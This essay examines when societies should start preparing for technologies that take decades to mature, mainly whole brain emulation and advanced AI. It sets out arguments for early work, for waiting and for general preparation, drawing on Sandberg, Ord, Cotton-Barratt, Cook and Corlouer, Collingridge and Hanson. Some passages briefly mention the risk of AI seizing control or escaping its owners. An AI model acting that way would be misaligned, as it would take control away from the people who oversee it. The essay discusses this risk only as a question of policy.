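# Early and global preparation for transformative technologies that take decades to mature

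## What the argument claims

A transformative technology would change economies, politics or human life on the scale of industrialisation. Some candidates may need decades of research before they work, and some may never work. Societies may also need decades to adapt their laws, institutions and habits. It is therefore hard to say when preparation should start, or whether a technology that may never work deserves attention at all.

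In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014) discusses whole brain emulation (WBE), the copying of a brain's workings into software. He argues that even someone who doubts that WBE will ever be feasible has reason to watch for trends that point towards it, because adapting may require "significant early and global effort taking decades". He makes this argument in the introduction, before presenting a statistical model of when WBE might arrive. He does not derive the figure of decades there, but a footnote refers to two companion papers. The same reasoning would apply to any technology that matures slowly and takes a long time to adapt to.

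### Whole brain emulation and advanced AI

Whole brain emulation (WBE) would be a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, and so its behaviour. A machine would scan the brain, software would work out the neural circuits from the scan, and a computer would run the resulting model, which would be connected to a virtual or robotic body.

The word "internal" distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as matching a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation as matching them because the same causal processes run inside it. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up.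 An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

Some projects with similar-sounding aims are therefore not WBE. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. Researchers will train it on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scanners work from outside the skull, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge that such non-invasive imaging cannot supply the neuron-by-neuron detail that emulation needs.

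Brain emulation research is still at the scale of insects and worms. The largest finished connectome, a map of all the connections between neurons in a nervous system, is that of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, put its size at over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain describe modelling it as out of reach. Emulation also requires knowing how the connected neurons behave, which researchers still have to find out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

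Advanced AI means AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, or more. Developers build it by training software on data and need not copy a brain, but it is still related to whole brain emulation (WBE). In its profile *Whole brain emulation*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours counts WBE as one kind of AI and thinks it is likely this century unless other kinds come first and change the course of events. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* discusses the hopes that emulation might be a safer route to powerful AI or a way to multiply trusted human thinkers at a critical time.

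### Four claims in one sentence

Sandberg's argument for watching WBE combines four claims: the consequences would be large, adaptation is slow, people can see signs of the technology in advance, and the effort must be global. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the effect on the argument depends on which ones are rejected.

Sandberg's list of consequences includes software intelligence, human capital that an employer could copy like a file, new ethical problems and, depending on one's philosophy, immortality. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American essay on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, explains why emulations could be powerful. An emulation might think much faster than a person, and its owner might copy it many times, turning one uploaded brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. WBE could also work without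 having such large effects. If each emulation needed a supercomputer and ran slower than a biological brain, it would be a research instrument, and slow adaptation would do little harm. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, one of the two companion papers, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) suggest that an earlier arrival looks safer because slower processors would make the effects more gradual.

As for slow adaptation, in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg gave examples of what would need to change. The law would have to settle whether a contract binds both the person who signed it and his copy, what happens to his marriage, and who answers for a crime he committed before the copying. Copies might also stuff ballot boxes or claim shares of the original's property. A legislature could decide in a single session that a person and all his copies share one vote, but enforcing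 that rule, or agreeing on whether a copy is a person at all, might take a generation. If the slowest of these changes took only two or three years, there would be no need to begin decades ahead, even if the consequences were as large as Sandberg fears.

80,000 Hours expects visible signs because it expects researchers to emulate a roundworm before they emulate a human, which would give society some time to adapt. Sandberg is less sure. He expects plenty of warning if computing power is the last missing piece, but if the last piece is understanding neurons, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after a long period without apparent progress. If there are no signs, watching for them is pointless, but the case for early preparation is stronger because nobody can safely wait for a signal.

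Whether preparation must be global is a separate question from how long it takes. A country could write its own inheritance law for copies without asking its neighbours, while a quick technical fix might still require every country to adopt it. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the arrival of emulation is more likely to destabilise geopolitics if computing time proves easy to steal, which is one reason to think that borders will matter little. If they are wrong and each country can manage alone, the work will be easier to organise but will take just as long.

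### Six terms for measuring time

People discussing early preparation easily confuse several periods of time, and a household example helps to separate them. An elderly woman lives alone on the fourth floor of a building without a lift. In 2020 she falls on the stairs, and her children realise that she may become unable to climb them. They start looking for another flat in 2023. In 2025 she can no longer climb the stairs, which corresponds to the technology's arrival. Selling her flat, buying another and moving take three years.

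| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The changes in law, institutions, infrastructure, knowledge and norms that let a society live with a technology safely | Selling, buying and moving |
| Adaptation time | The years that adaptation takes once it has begun in earnest | 3 years |
| Early indicator | A measurable development that makes the arrival of a technology more likely or nearer | The fall in 2020 |
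| Warning time | The years between a recognised early indicator and the arrival | 5 years (2020 to 2025) |
| Decision delay | The years between an early indicator and the moment when those who must act begin to act | 3 years (2020 to 2023) |
| Lead time | The years between the start of preparation and the arrival | 2 years (2023 to 2025) |

The family had five years' warning for a job that takes three years, and they still finished a year late, because they spent three of the five years not deciding. When people wait for a sign before they prepare, lead time is warning time minus decision delay. They are ready on time only if

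warning time ≥ decision delay + adaptation time.

The children could act before any sign appears. If they had moved their mother in 2015, when she still climbed the stairs easily, the lead time would have been ten years and the warning time would not have mattered.

For WBE, an early indicator might be a fall in the expected cost of mapping a mouse brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, of up to 17 years' work and at least $7 billion for human proofreading alone. The essay now describes a possible path to the same map in about five years for $100 million. Nobody has yet built the map at that price, so only the forecast cost has fallen, but an observer can track that forecast.

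### Why a small chance does not settle the matter

Sandberg addresses people who think WBE improbable, so his argument has to hold even at low odds. He compares the cost of monitoring with the loss it might prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that WBE has a 1 in 100 chance of arriving, that meeting it unprepared would cost $10 trillion, and that monitoring would prompt enough action to avoid 1 percent of that loss. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion. A monitoring group with a budget of $5 million a year would cost $150 million over thirty years, so the expected saving is several times the cost, even though WBE will probably never arrive. This result depends mostly on the assumption that somebody acts on what the group finds.

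*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about AI, rests on a similar principle, that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to justify concern. Critics may object that nobody has proper statistics for an unprecedented technology. The paper responds that doing nothing is also a choice, and that risk managers always work with rough and contested expert judgments.

A harder objection is known as "Pascal's mugging". A mugger with no weapon promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. However unlikely he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward large enough that accepting has the higher expected value. If tiny chances count, a large enough claimed disaster could justify almost any demand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. For WBE, it isn't enough to reply that watching takes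 little effort, because the mugger also asks for little, and one can imagine endless technologies that would each deserve that effort. The better answer is that informed people do not treat WBE as a fantasy. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and the median respondent gave a chance of around 40 percent that a successful emulation could in theory come from the structure of a preserved brain. The median date for a human emulation was much later, around 2125. Only about 7 percent of the larger group they contacted replied, so the respondents may be unusually interested in the subject.

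A sceptic might still offer a much lower number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event *provided that the argument behind it is sound*. Say that someone argues from the physics of the brain that WBE has a one-in-a-million chance this century. If there is a 5 percent chance that the argument contains a mistake, and a 10 percent chance of WBE in that case, the overall probability is

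0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005,

about 5,000 times the sceptic's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The correction has much less effect on moderate doubt. A sceptic who started at 2 percent would end, on the same assumptions, at 2.4 percent.

### Watching and preparing

Sandberg recommends that doubters monitor the technology by choosing early indicators, checking them at intervals and reporting to people who can act. Preparing means doing some of the adaptation in advance, such as drafting laws, negotiating agreements and building institutions. It costs more than monitoring, and some of the work will be wasted if the technology never comes or comes in an unexpected form.

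Watching for a technology can therefore be worthwhile even when the odds of its arrival are too low to justify preparing for it, because watching is how people would learn that the odds had changed. In the invented example, suppose full preparation costs $20 billion and avoids 10 percent of the loss. At a 1 in 100 chance of arrival, the expected saving is $10 billion, half the cost of preparation. At 1 in 20, the saving is $50 billion, two and a half times the cost.

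Other writers on WBE call for more than monitoring. The Scientific American essay says uploading is probably decades or centuries away but deserves serious attention now, since waiting until the technology is available could be too late. It also raises the possibility of slowing research in neuroscience and brain imaging, but judges that the research's near-term benefits probably outweigh the risk. The *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to WBE, holds that people must settle questions of identity, moral status and responsibility before the technology matures.

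Sandberg's modest advice is in some tension with the reason he gives for it. If adaptation takes thirty years and the first clear sign comes fifteen years before the technology arrives, even people who spot the sign immediately and act at once will start fifteen years too late. Watching is enough only if the warning leaves time to adapt. The slower adaptation is, the less likely that is, and the more depends on what people do before there is any sign.

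There are three main views on how to prepare for a transformative technology that takes decades to mature. The first is to start adapting to a particular technology decades ahead, while its arrival is still uncertain. The second is to leave the specific work until the technology is nearer and its form is clear. The third is to build a general capacity to adapt, meaning institutions, knowledge and decision-making habits that would help with whichever technology arrives.

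## The case for starting decades before arrival

Waiting for a warning sign is safe only if the sign comes early enough for governments to decide to act and then adapt before the technology arrives. This condition easily fails. Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology arrives 8 years after the first recognised sign, governments take 2 years to decide to act, and laws, courts and officials take 15 years to adapt. Governments that wait for the sign will start adapting 6 years before the technology arrives and finish 9 years after.

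To be ready on time, governments must start the work 9 years before the sign appears if the work stops while they deliberate. If it continues during the deliberation, they can start 7 years before the sign, because those 7 years and the 8 after it add up to the 15 the work takes. Either way, they have to pay for years of work with no sign to justify it.

In practice nobody knows the warning time in advance. Suppose it is equally likely to be 25 years or 5 years, and the other two figures stay the same, so governments still need 17 years. They would finish 8 years early with the longer warning but 12 years late with the shorter one, so waiting would fail half the time. The average warning time can hide this risk. If adaptation took 12 years, governments would need 14 years in total, less than the average warning of 15, but waiting would still fail whenever the warning was 5 years.

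If governments finished the slowest steps, 12 of the 15 years' work, before any sign of the technology, they could complete the remaining 3 years' work even with only 5 years' warning. Deciding faster would not be enough, because 5 years is too short for all the work even without delay. But if a technology has only a 1 in 100 chance of ever arriving, this early work has only a 1 in 200 chance of making the difference, so its cost and the choice of which steps come first matter a good deal.

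Only the record of earlier changes can show whether 15 years is realistic. If the figure were 3 years, waiting would work in all of these cases.

### Which work gains from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord weighed the reasons for working early against those for working late. He was writing about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but most of his reasoning applies to any preparation that lasts decades.

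His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Someone preparing for whole brain emulation could make the same kind of mistake. They might draft inheritance rules for copied people, then find that the first emulations are of mice and the urgent gap is in animal welfare law.

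Against this, Ord sets four effects that favour early work:

- **Course setting.** A movement may be training specialists against one particular risk when it needs generalists. The sooner somebody notices, the fewer people train for the wrong job.
- **Self-improvement.** A student gains more from a degree at the start of a career than near the end, because there are more years in which to use it. The same holds for an organisation that becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse.
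- **Growth.** Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour two or three decades later. Recruiting can do better. Ord thinks an early hour spent on it could well produce a hundred hours of work later, until the people who are easiest to interest have joined.
- **Serial depth.** Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth is up, and hiring more of them does not change that. Some research also consists of a long series of steps.

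Ord concludes that people should first choose a direction, improve their skills and enlarge the field, and leave most direct work on particular risks for later, while allowing enough time for steps that must be done in sequence. Money, political influence and committed supporters are worth accumulating early because people can redirect them when the danger becomes clearer. He thinks it plausible that research on particular risks in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much value. If both guesses are right, the value of an hour of early work could vary a hundredfold depending on its kind.

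He does allow for some specific research early on. It can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, and give supporters something concrete to organize around.

Of the four effects, serial depth matters most to the claim that adaptation takes decades, and Ord is least sure of it. He notes that examples from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, but firms can give orders to their own staff. Adapting to emulation might mean agreeing on a definition of a copy, then negotiating a treaty, passing national laws, training inspectors and waiting for the first court rulings, and few of these steps can start before the previous one ends. If such a sequence takes thirty years, Ord's advice to postpone direct work would not hold for its early steps.

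His advice also depends on how much time remains. In 2014 he relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median answer was a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, though leading researchers gave a later date of 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for recruits to learn and for money to grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasts have since moved earlier and warns that many preparations may not mature in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

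### Preparing for an unknown date

Ord's analysis assumes that we know roughly when the danger will arrive. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered the case where the date is very uncertain. He concluded that, other things being equal, this uncertainty should lead people to work earlier and give more attention to risks that might come early.

He assumes that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, that extra work on a problem brings diminishing returns, and that more people will work on the problem in future. Under these assumptions, many others will have had time to work on the danger if it comes late, but if it comes early, today's workers are almost the only ones who can help, and each of them makes up a large share of the total effort.

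The diminishing returns come from a separate essay, in which Cotton-Barratt considers problems so unfamiliar that nobody can say within a factor of ten how hard they are. He supposes that a problem yields once people have put in a certain amount of work, and not before. If that amount is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between a minimum *x* and a maximum *y*, then

chance of success by the time people have done *z* units of work = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

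and the chance that one more unit brings success is

1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

In a hypothetical example, a problem takes somewhere between 10 and 100,000 person-years to solve, and each doubling of the work done raises the chance of success by about 7.5 percentage points. Going from 100 person-years to 200 therefore helps as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000, which takes twenty times as much work. An extra person-year is worth twenty times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 2,000.

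Now add the uncertain date. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the technology arrives early, when people have done only 100 person-years of work, and a 90 percent chance that it arrives late, when they have done 2,000. A person-year done now counts in both cases, so its relative value is

0.10/100 + 0.90/2000 = 0.00145.

A person-year done later, after the early date has passed, helps only if arrival is late:

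0.90/2000 = 0.00045.

The early year is worth about 3.2 times as much as the later one. More than two thirds of its value comes from the unlikely case of early arrival. Dividing the two values by ln(*y*/*x*), here about 9.2, gives the actual chances of changing the outcome, roughly 1 in 6,400 for the early year and 1 in 20,500 for the later one.

This calculation leaves out both nearsightedness and growth. Adding them changes the ranking:

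| Use of one person-year | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Direct work later | 0.00045 |
| Direct work now, as useful as later work | 0.00145 |
| Direct work now, a tenth as useful whenever the technology arrives | 0.000145 |
| Direct work now, half as useful if arrival is early and a tenth as useful if it is late | 0.000545 |
| Recruiting now, yielding ten person-years of later work but none in time for early arrival | 0.0045 |

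With Ord's factor of one tenth, direct work is better left until later, because in this example early work must be at least 31 percent as useful as later work to be worth doing first. The fourth row may be the fairest comparison, because people can see more clearly what would help against a danger twenty years away than one sixty years away. In that row, the early year of work is slightly more valuable. Recruiting is the best option if each recruiter produces ten later workers, but it contributes nothing if the technology comes early.

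The argument also depends on the chance of early arrival. If that chance is 1 percent instead of 10, the early person-year is worth only 20 percent more than the later one, even with no allowance for nearsightedness. The argument is therefore weak for anyone who thinks early emulation is very unlikely.

Cotton-Barratt used the same reasoning to compare two kinds of work on AI safety, one suited to AI arriving within 20 years and the other to AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead. He wrote S for the soon problem and L for the later one. In his direct-value model, where work today has no effect on how much others do,

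v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here v is the value of a little extra work, p the probability of facing the problem, n the relevance of work done today, and r the total work the problem will receive before the world needs a solution. The median estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable, even though the colleagues thought early arrival much less likely.

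His growth model makes the opposite assumption about other people's work. If someone adds 1 percent to the work already done on a problem, the total stays 1 percent higher for good, because attention attracts more attention. The future total then drops out of the formula and only past work, h, remains:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

With a median estimate of 3 for the ratio of past work, the result is 0.66, which favors the later problem by about 50%. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models, and he reads them as weak support for more work on early arrival. The support is weak because only five people gave estimates for most of the quantities, and they disagreed widely. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every ratio and 153 with the highest.

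He also gives a reason, separate from the formulas, to expect people to neglect early scenarios. If a danger has a 1 percent chance of coming soon, the people who prepare for it will look foolish afterwards 99 times in 100, and few will devote twenty years to work with those odds.

The argument from neglect still has critics. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares the full automation of AI research by 2027 with the same event in 2035 and 2045. Later arrival would give people more time to accumulate money and understanding, and Forethought estimates that a future in which humans keep control would be 30 to 50 percent better if automation arrived in 2035 rather than 2027. At 50 percent, someone who could cut the risk of AI seizing control by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the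 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well be able to do this and should concentrate on early arrival, while funders probably have more influence if arrival is somewhat later, since large sums take time to spend well.

Preparing for late arrival can also require an early start. Forethought's examples include supporting junior politicians who may rise to senior office and building up AI safety research in China. Neither would bring benefits by 2027, and waiting until the 2040s to start would lose most of their value.

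### How fast to spend

The arguments so far compare one unit of work with another. Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated a whole schedule of spending in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for advanced AI.

Their model has a single funder who each year divides money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Savings earn interest. Research and influence build up with spending and fade with time. With the values that Cook thought most likely, the stock of research changes each year by

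(spending on research)^0.3 − 3 percent of the existing stock.

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and multiplying it by ten only about doubles the result. Influence responds even less to extra money and loses half its value in under three years. Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder wants the schedule with the highest overall chance of success, adding up over every possible arrival year:

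probability of arrival in that year × chance of success at that year's preparedness × a discount of 2 percent a year.

The discount covers other disasters that would make the work useless.

Cook and Corlouer found that funders should generally spend between 5 and 35 percent of their capital each year, when by their estimate the actual rate was at most 3 percent. The best rate varied a great deal with the assumed arrival date:

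| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

These are approximate yearly averages for 2022 to 2030. The hard cases with later arrival are shown as ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places. A harder problem means spending faster if AGI is close, but slower if it is decades away, because the funder then has time to save up for a larger effort.

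The benefit of using the best schedule also shrinks when the technology is further away. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year, the best schedule improved the model's measure of success by 39 percent in the medium case with arrival around 2030, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with arrival around 2050. On these figures, someone preparing for a difficult and distant technology would lose little by spending at a steady, moderate rate.

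The exact percentages are not very reliable. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes no longer. When he let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, far below the top of the headline range. He also assumed that the funders' capital was growing by 20 percent a year. More than half of the $32.3 billion behind that estimate was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of publication. The model leaves out the risk that savings vanish before anyone uses them, which is an argument for spending early.

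Cook and Corlouer model warning as a "fire alarm", a short period before arrival in which the funder knows the date. They found that a reliable alarm justifies spending more before it sounds, rather than saving until then. This is probably because they assumed that last-minute money would buy very little research, but that researchers with a large body of earlier work would make better use of the final months. However, this part of the model is flawed because spending has one exponent before the alarm and another after it, so the comparison between early and late money changes if one counts in dollars instead of millions of dollars. The figures in the table assume no alarm, so this flaw doesn't affect them.

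### When the same reasoning favours waiting

Changing a few assumptions reverses these results. The essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* also models a funder who can spend on safety research or invest, and it recommends spending nothing while arrival within the decade is very unlikely. With a median arrival date of 2050, spending peaks at about 3 percent a year. With a median a century away, the funder saves for fifty years and then spends about 1 percent a year. The neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation was around 2125, about a century away, so a funder who followed the essay's advice for emulation would spend nothing until the 2070s.

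Much of the disagreement comes from the essay's assumption that money can turn into research instantly and at any scale. Under that assumption, a crash programme costs no more per result than a slow one, so the funder may as well collect interest first. In Cook and Corlouer's model, ten times the money in one year buys only twice the research, so the funder has to spread the work over many years. Which assumption fits depends on how quickly money can help a society adapt. A society that can adapt quickly by spending more can wait, but a generation of judges who understand copied people would be hard to train quickly with any amount of money.

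The case for delay can be even stronger for labour than for money. In a discussion below the essay, its author considers a field that has 1 percent of the workforce it needs and grows by 20 percent a year if its members work on recruitment. With a median arrival date of 2050, the best plan under the model is for everyone to recruit until 2050 and only then begin research. Cook and Corlouer's second model, which replaces money with a stock of skills, people and trust, favours delay less strongly. For median arrival in 2040 or 2050, the field should use up only about 3 percent of that stock a year on direct work that soon loses its value. Both results support Ord's view that enlarging the field comes first, but following either plan would leave the field poorly prepared if the technology arrived early.

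Some problems give no reward below a minimum effort. Cotton-Barratt points out that his logarithmic rule fails when a task includes a large, predictable component. Suppose that adaptation in the worked example needs at least 1,000 person-years, because a country must train thousands of officials however good its plans are. If the technology arrives after only 100 person-years of work, one more makes no difference, so an early year has no advantage over a later one. The S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model can have a similar effect. In one of their cases, the funder should save even though AGI will probably arrive by about 2030, because success by then is very unlikely and a larger effort later could achieve much more. Their rule of thumb holds only if the discount rate is low and influence either stays affordable or matters little.

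Early work may also go out of date. This problem is close to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows what it will do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models when AI developers should pause to do safety research, finds that waiting is better only if stronger AI models make the research more productive and knowledge gained early would also have lost value by the time people needed it. Work on emulation law could meet both conditions if the first working systems look nothing like what lawyers expected. A trained workforce or a habit of cooperation between regulators should last longer.

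Finally, these spending models treat all funders as a single funder. But a government that expects its neighbours to pay for early research may prefer to save its own money and use their results. If every government reasons this way, none starts, even when each would have gained from an early joint effort.

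## The case for waiting, or for preparing in general terms

Starting early helps only if people know roughly what to do. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that they usually don't. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee which changes it needs. By the time they can see the need, "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, 2016).

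In 1900, for example, a city council could have kept cars out of the centre without hurting many people, but councillors had little reason to expect smog or suburbs without shops. By 1970 they knew about both, but so many voters drove to work that keeping cars out would have hurt far more people.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains why people rarely understand a technology's effects while they can still easily control it. An early technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after firms have built it into products that are widely used. By then, people have reasons to resist any change. A parliament could ban the copying of human minds today without anyone losing a job, but its members would be guessing whether the ban was wise. Once firms employed a million copies, members would know far more, but the firms, their customers and the copies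 themselves would all have something to lose.

### Decisions that stay correctable

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and did not ask them to forecast better. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, if the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and if they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. He gave the same advice in other forms, such as keeping a wide range of options open and choosing systems that people can control even if they can't predict them.

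Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,000 megawatts more in ten years but is unsure. One large power station takes ten years to build, so the company must commit now. If it builds small plants that take two years each, it can wait eight years and then order as many as it needs. Small plants may cost more per megawatt, and the extra cost is the price of being able to decide later.

Legislators could treat whole brain emulation in the same way. A law on copies that lapses after five years unless parliament renews it is easier to correct than a constitutional amendment, and a licence for ten emulated mice is easier to withdraw than one for a whole industry. This approach takes more than waiting, because somebody has to insist on such limits before the industry exists.

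Some first steps fail the test however carefully people take them. If a laboratory runs an emulation of a person and then regrets making it, switching it off may amount to killing somebody. If thieves publish the file, nobody can get all the copies back. People also have to agree on what counts as a mistake. An employer who profits from copies and a copy who wants to stop working would disagree about whether the policy had failed. Such disagreements make accountability, public engagement and the role of experts important, and Genus and Stirling reassess Collingridge's work in light of these later concerns in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

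### Saving resources until the problem is visible

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, thinks most work on a distant technology should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he accepts that advanced AI will be a large part of the world when it comes and will deserve a fair amount of effort. But he argues that people will know more later and can save their money until then, so anyone who wants to spend it sooner has to explain why this problem is an exception.

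He asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Founding a field of research on nuclear war then would have been absurd. He says a field is worth building when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until people need it.

Hanson also doubts that much useful safety work is possible without a design to examine. Engineers planning a nuclear plant can imagine problems that never occur, because they can look at a drawing and see that a particular pipe might burst or a particular strut might give way. Most dangers are also like car crashes, small and frequent enough for people to learn from. He thinks 100 people would probably be enough for abstract thinking about what might go wrong, and even 10 might do.

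Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, adds that powerful agents such as armies and firms sometimes escape their owners' control, and that competition, law and liability insurance usually limit the damage. He sees no reason to expect worse from AI if it develops as other technologies have. He also argues that controlling past systems has usually depended on detailed knowledge of them, and that money invested now will pay for much more analysis once that knowledge exists.

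He concedes that if AI appeared suddenly, in one place and already too strong to influence, people could only act beforehand, and nobody would know how long beforehand. He thinks many people overestimate the likelihood of this, because innovation mostly consists of many small improvements. He cites the best locomotives, which improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and academic fields, where a few famous papers receive only a modest share of citations.

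A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a technology is on average 200 years away, and researchers must complete a number of equally difficult steps in sequence, each with a constant chance of completion at any time.

| Steps remaining | Average years per step | Chance of arrival within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 50 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 2 | practically zero |

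It may well be sensible to start preparing at once for a technology that depends on a single step, but if it depends on a hundred, the time to arrival will probably be within 10 or 20 percent of the average, which leaves plenty of time to prepare.

The calculation wrongly treats the average of 200 years as known. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the hundred remaining steps will take only about 20 years in all. The chance of arrival within 20 years is then about 5 percent, even if progress is as gradual as Hanson supposes. Gradual progress makes an early surprise unlikely only if researchers know how long the remaining steps will take.

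*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply on an internet forum, argues that the citation pattern common to most fields does not rule out sudden advances, since mathematics and engineering have the same pattern. Nobody knew how many steps remained in proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002, about a century after it was posed. Few people knew how close powered flight was until the Wright brothers had flown.

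The reply also uses Collingridge's observation as an argument against waiting. Today's research influences what kind of AI people will eventually build, and some kinds will be harder to control than others. Governments and laboratories can abandon a dangerous line of research with little loss while it is still decades from success, but once working code is public, it will be very hard to persuade everyone not to run it.

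Gradual arrival also doesn't guarantee that the remedies come in time. The reply describes a possible decade or two of worsening accidents, each followed by repairs that fail or make the AI less useful, while some countries regulate and others continue development. If the technology takes *N* years to develop and making it safe takes *N* + 5, safety would arrive five years late even if people saw the problem clearly.

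Hanson's own rule for building a field is to match the effort to the need, so if adaptation takes thirty years, work should start thirty years before the technology arrives. This suggests that he and Sandberg disagree more about quantities than about principle. The comparison with the year 1000 fits a technology several centuries away better than one thirty years away. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, traced much of Hanson's disagreement with people worried about AI to his forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away, compared with the 50 years that AI researchers gave. Forecasts have moved earlier since then, which weakens his case for waiting on AI. His case remains stronger for emulation, which the surveyed neuroscientists expected much later.

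Both men also want someone to monitor progress. Hanson says at least a few people should always be working on a problem, because someone must know enough to ask whether it is time to act. He proposes a tracking system in which experts list the hard parts of a problem and note which ones existing systems can handle. He has also studied US data on how automated about 800 occupations are, and found that what makes a job automated changed little over twenty years. The list of hard parts seems likely to give better warning, because job data would show a change only after firms had put the technology to work, which is too late if adaptation takes decades.

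False alarms are another cost of starting early. Enthusiasts have announced the age of space colonies for fifty years, Hanson says, so the public may ignore the announcement when it is finally true. He fears the same for AI, especially since a hundred careful experts cannot control what a hundred thousand fans say. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* answers that serious advocates take care to say that nobody knows the date, but it admits that many of them privately expect AI soon. People who want only a small monitoring effort can largely avoid this trap by publishing what they measure and making no announcement until it changes. (Some critics bring the opposite charge, that early concern hastened AI.)

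### Speculation as a cost

Attention can also be scarce. In *If and Then*, a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, Nordmann (2007) described arguments that begin with a possibility and end up treating it as a certainty. The speaker says that if a remote technology arrives, then some consequence will follow, and concludes that the consequence needs attention now, as if the technology were certain to come.

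Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If people could ever abolish ageing, they could fairly be asked whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann argued that some enthusiasts drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts that the research will succeed as an accomplice to murder. On their reasoning, people have a duty to fund the technology even though it is improbable.

Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, considered ethical concern a scarce resource. In 2007 doctors were already using deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes change a patient's movement and mood when switched on. He thought ethicists should be studying this treatment and that debates about mind-reading machines distracted from it. He also distinguished what the laws of nature permit from what engineers can build. A brain obeys physical laws, so perhaps no law forbids emulating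 one, but that does not mean anyone can build the scanner needed to do it.

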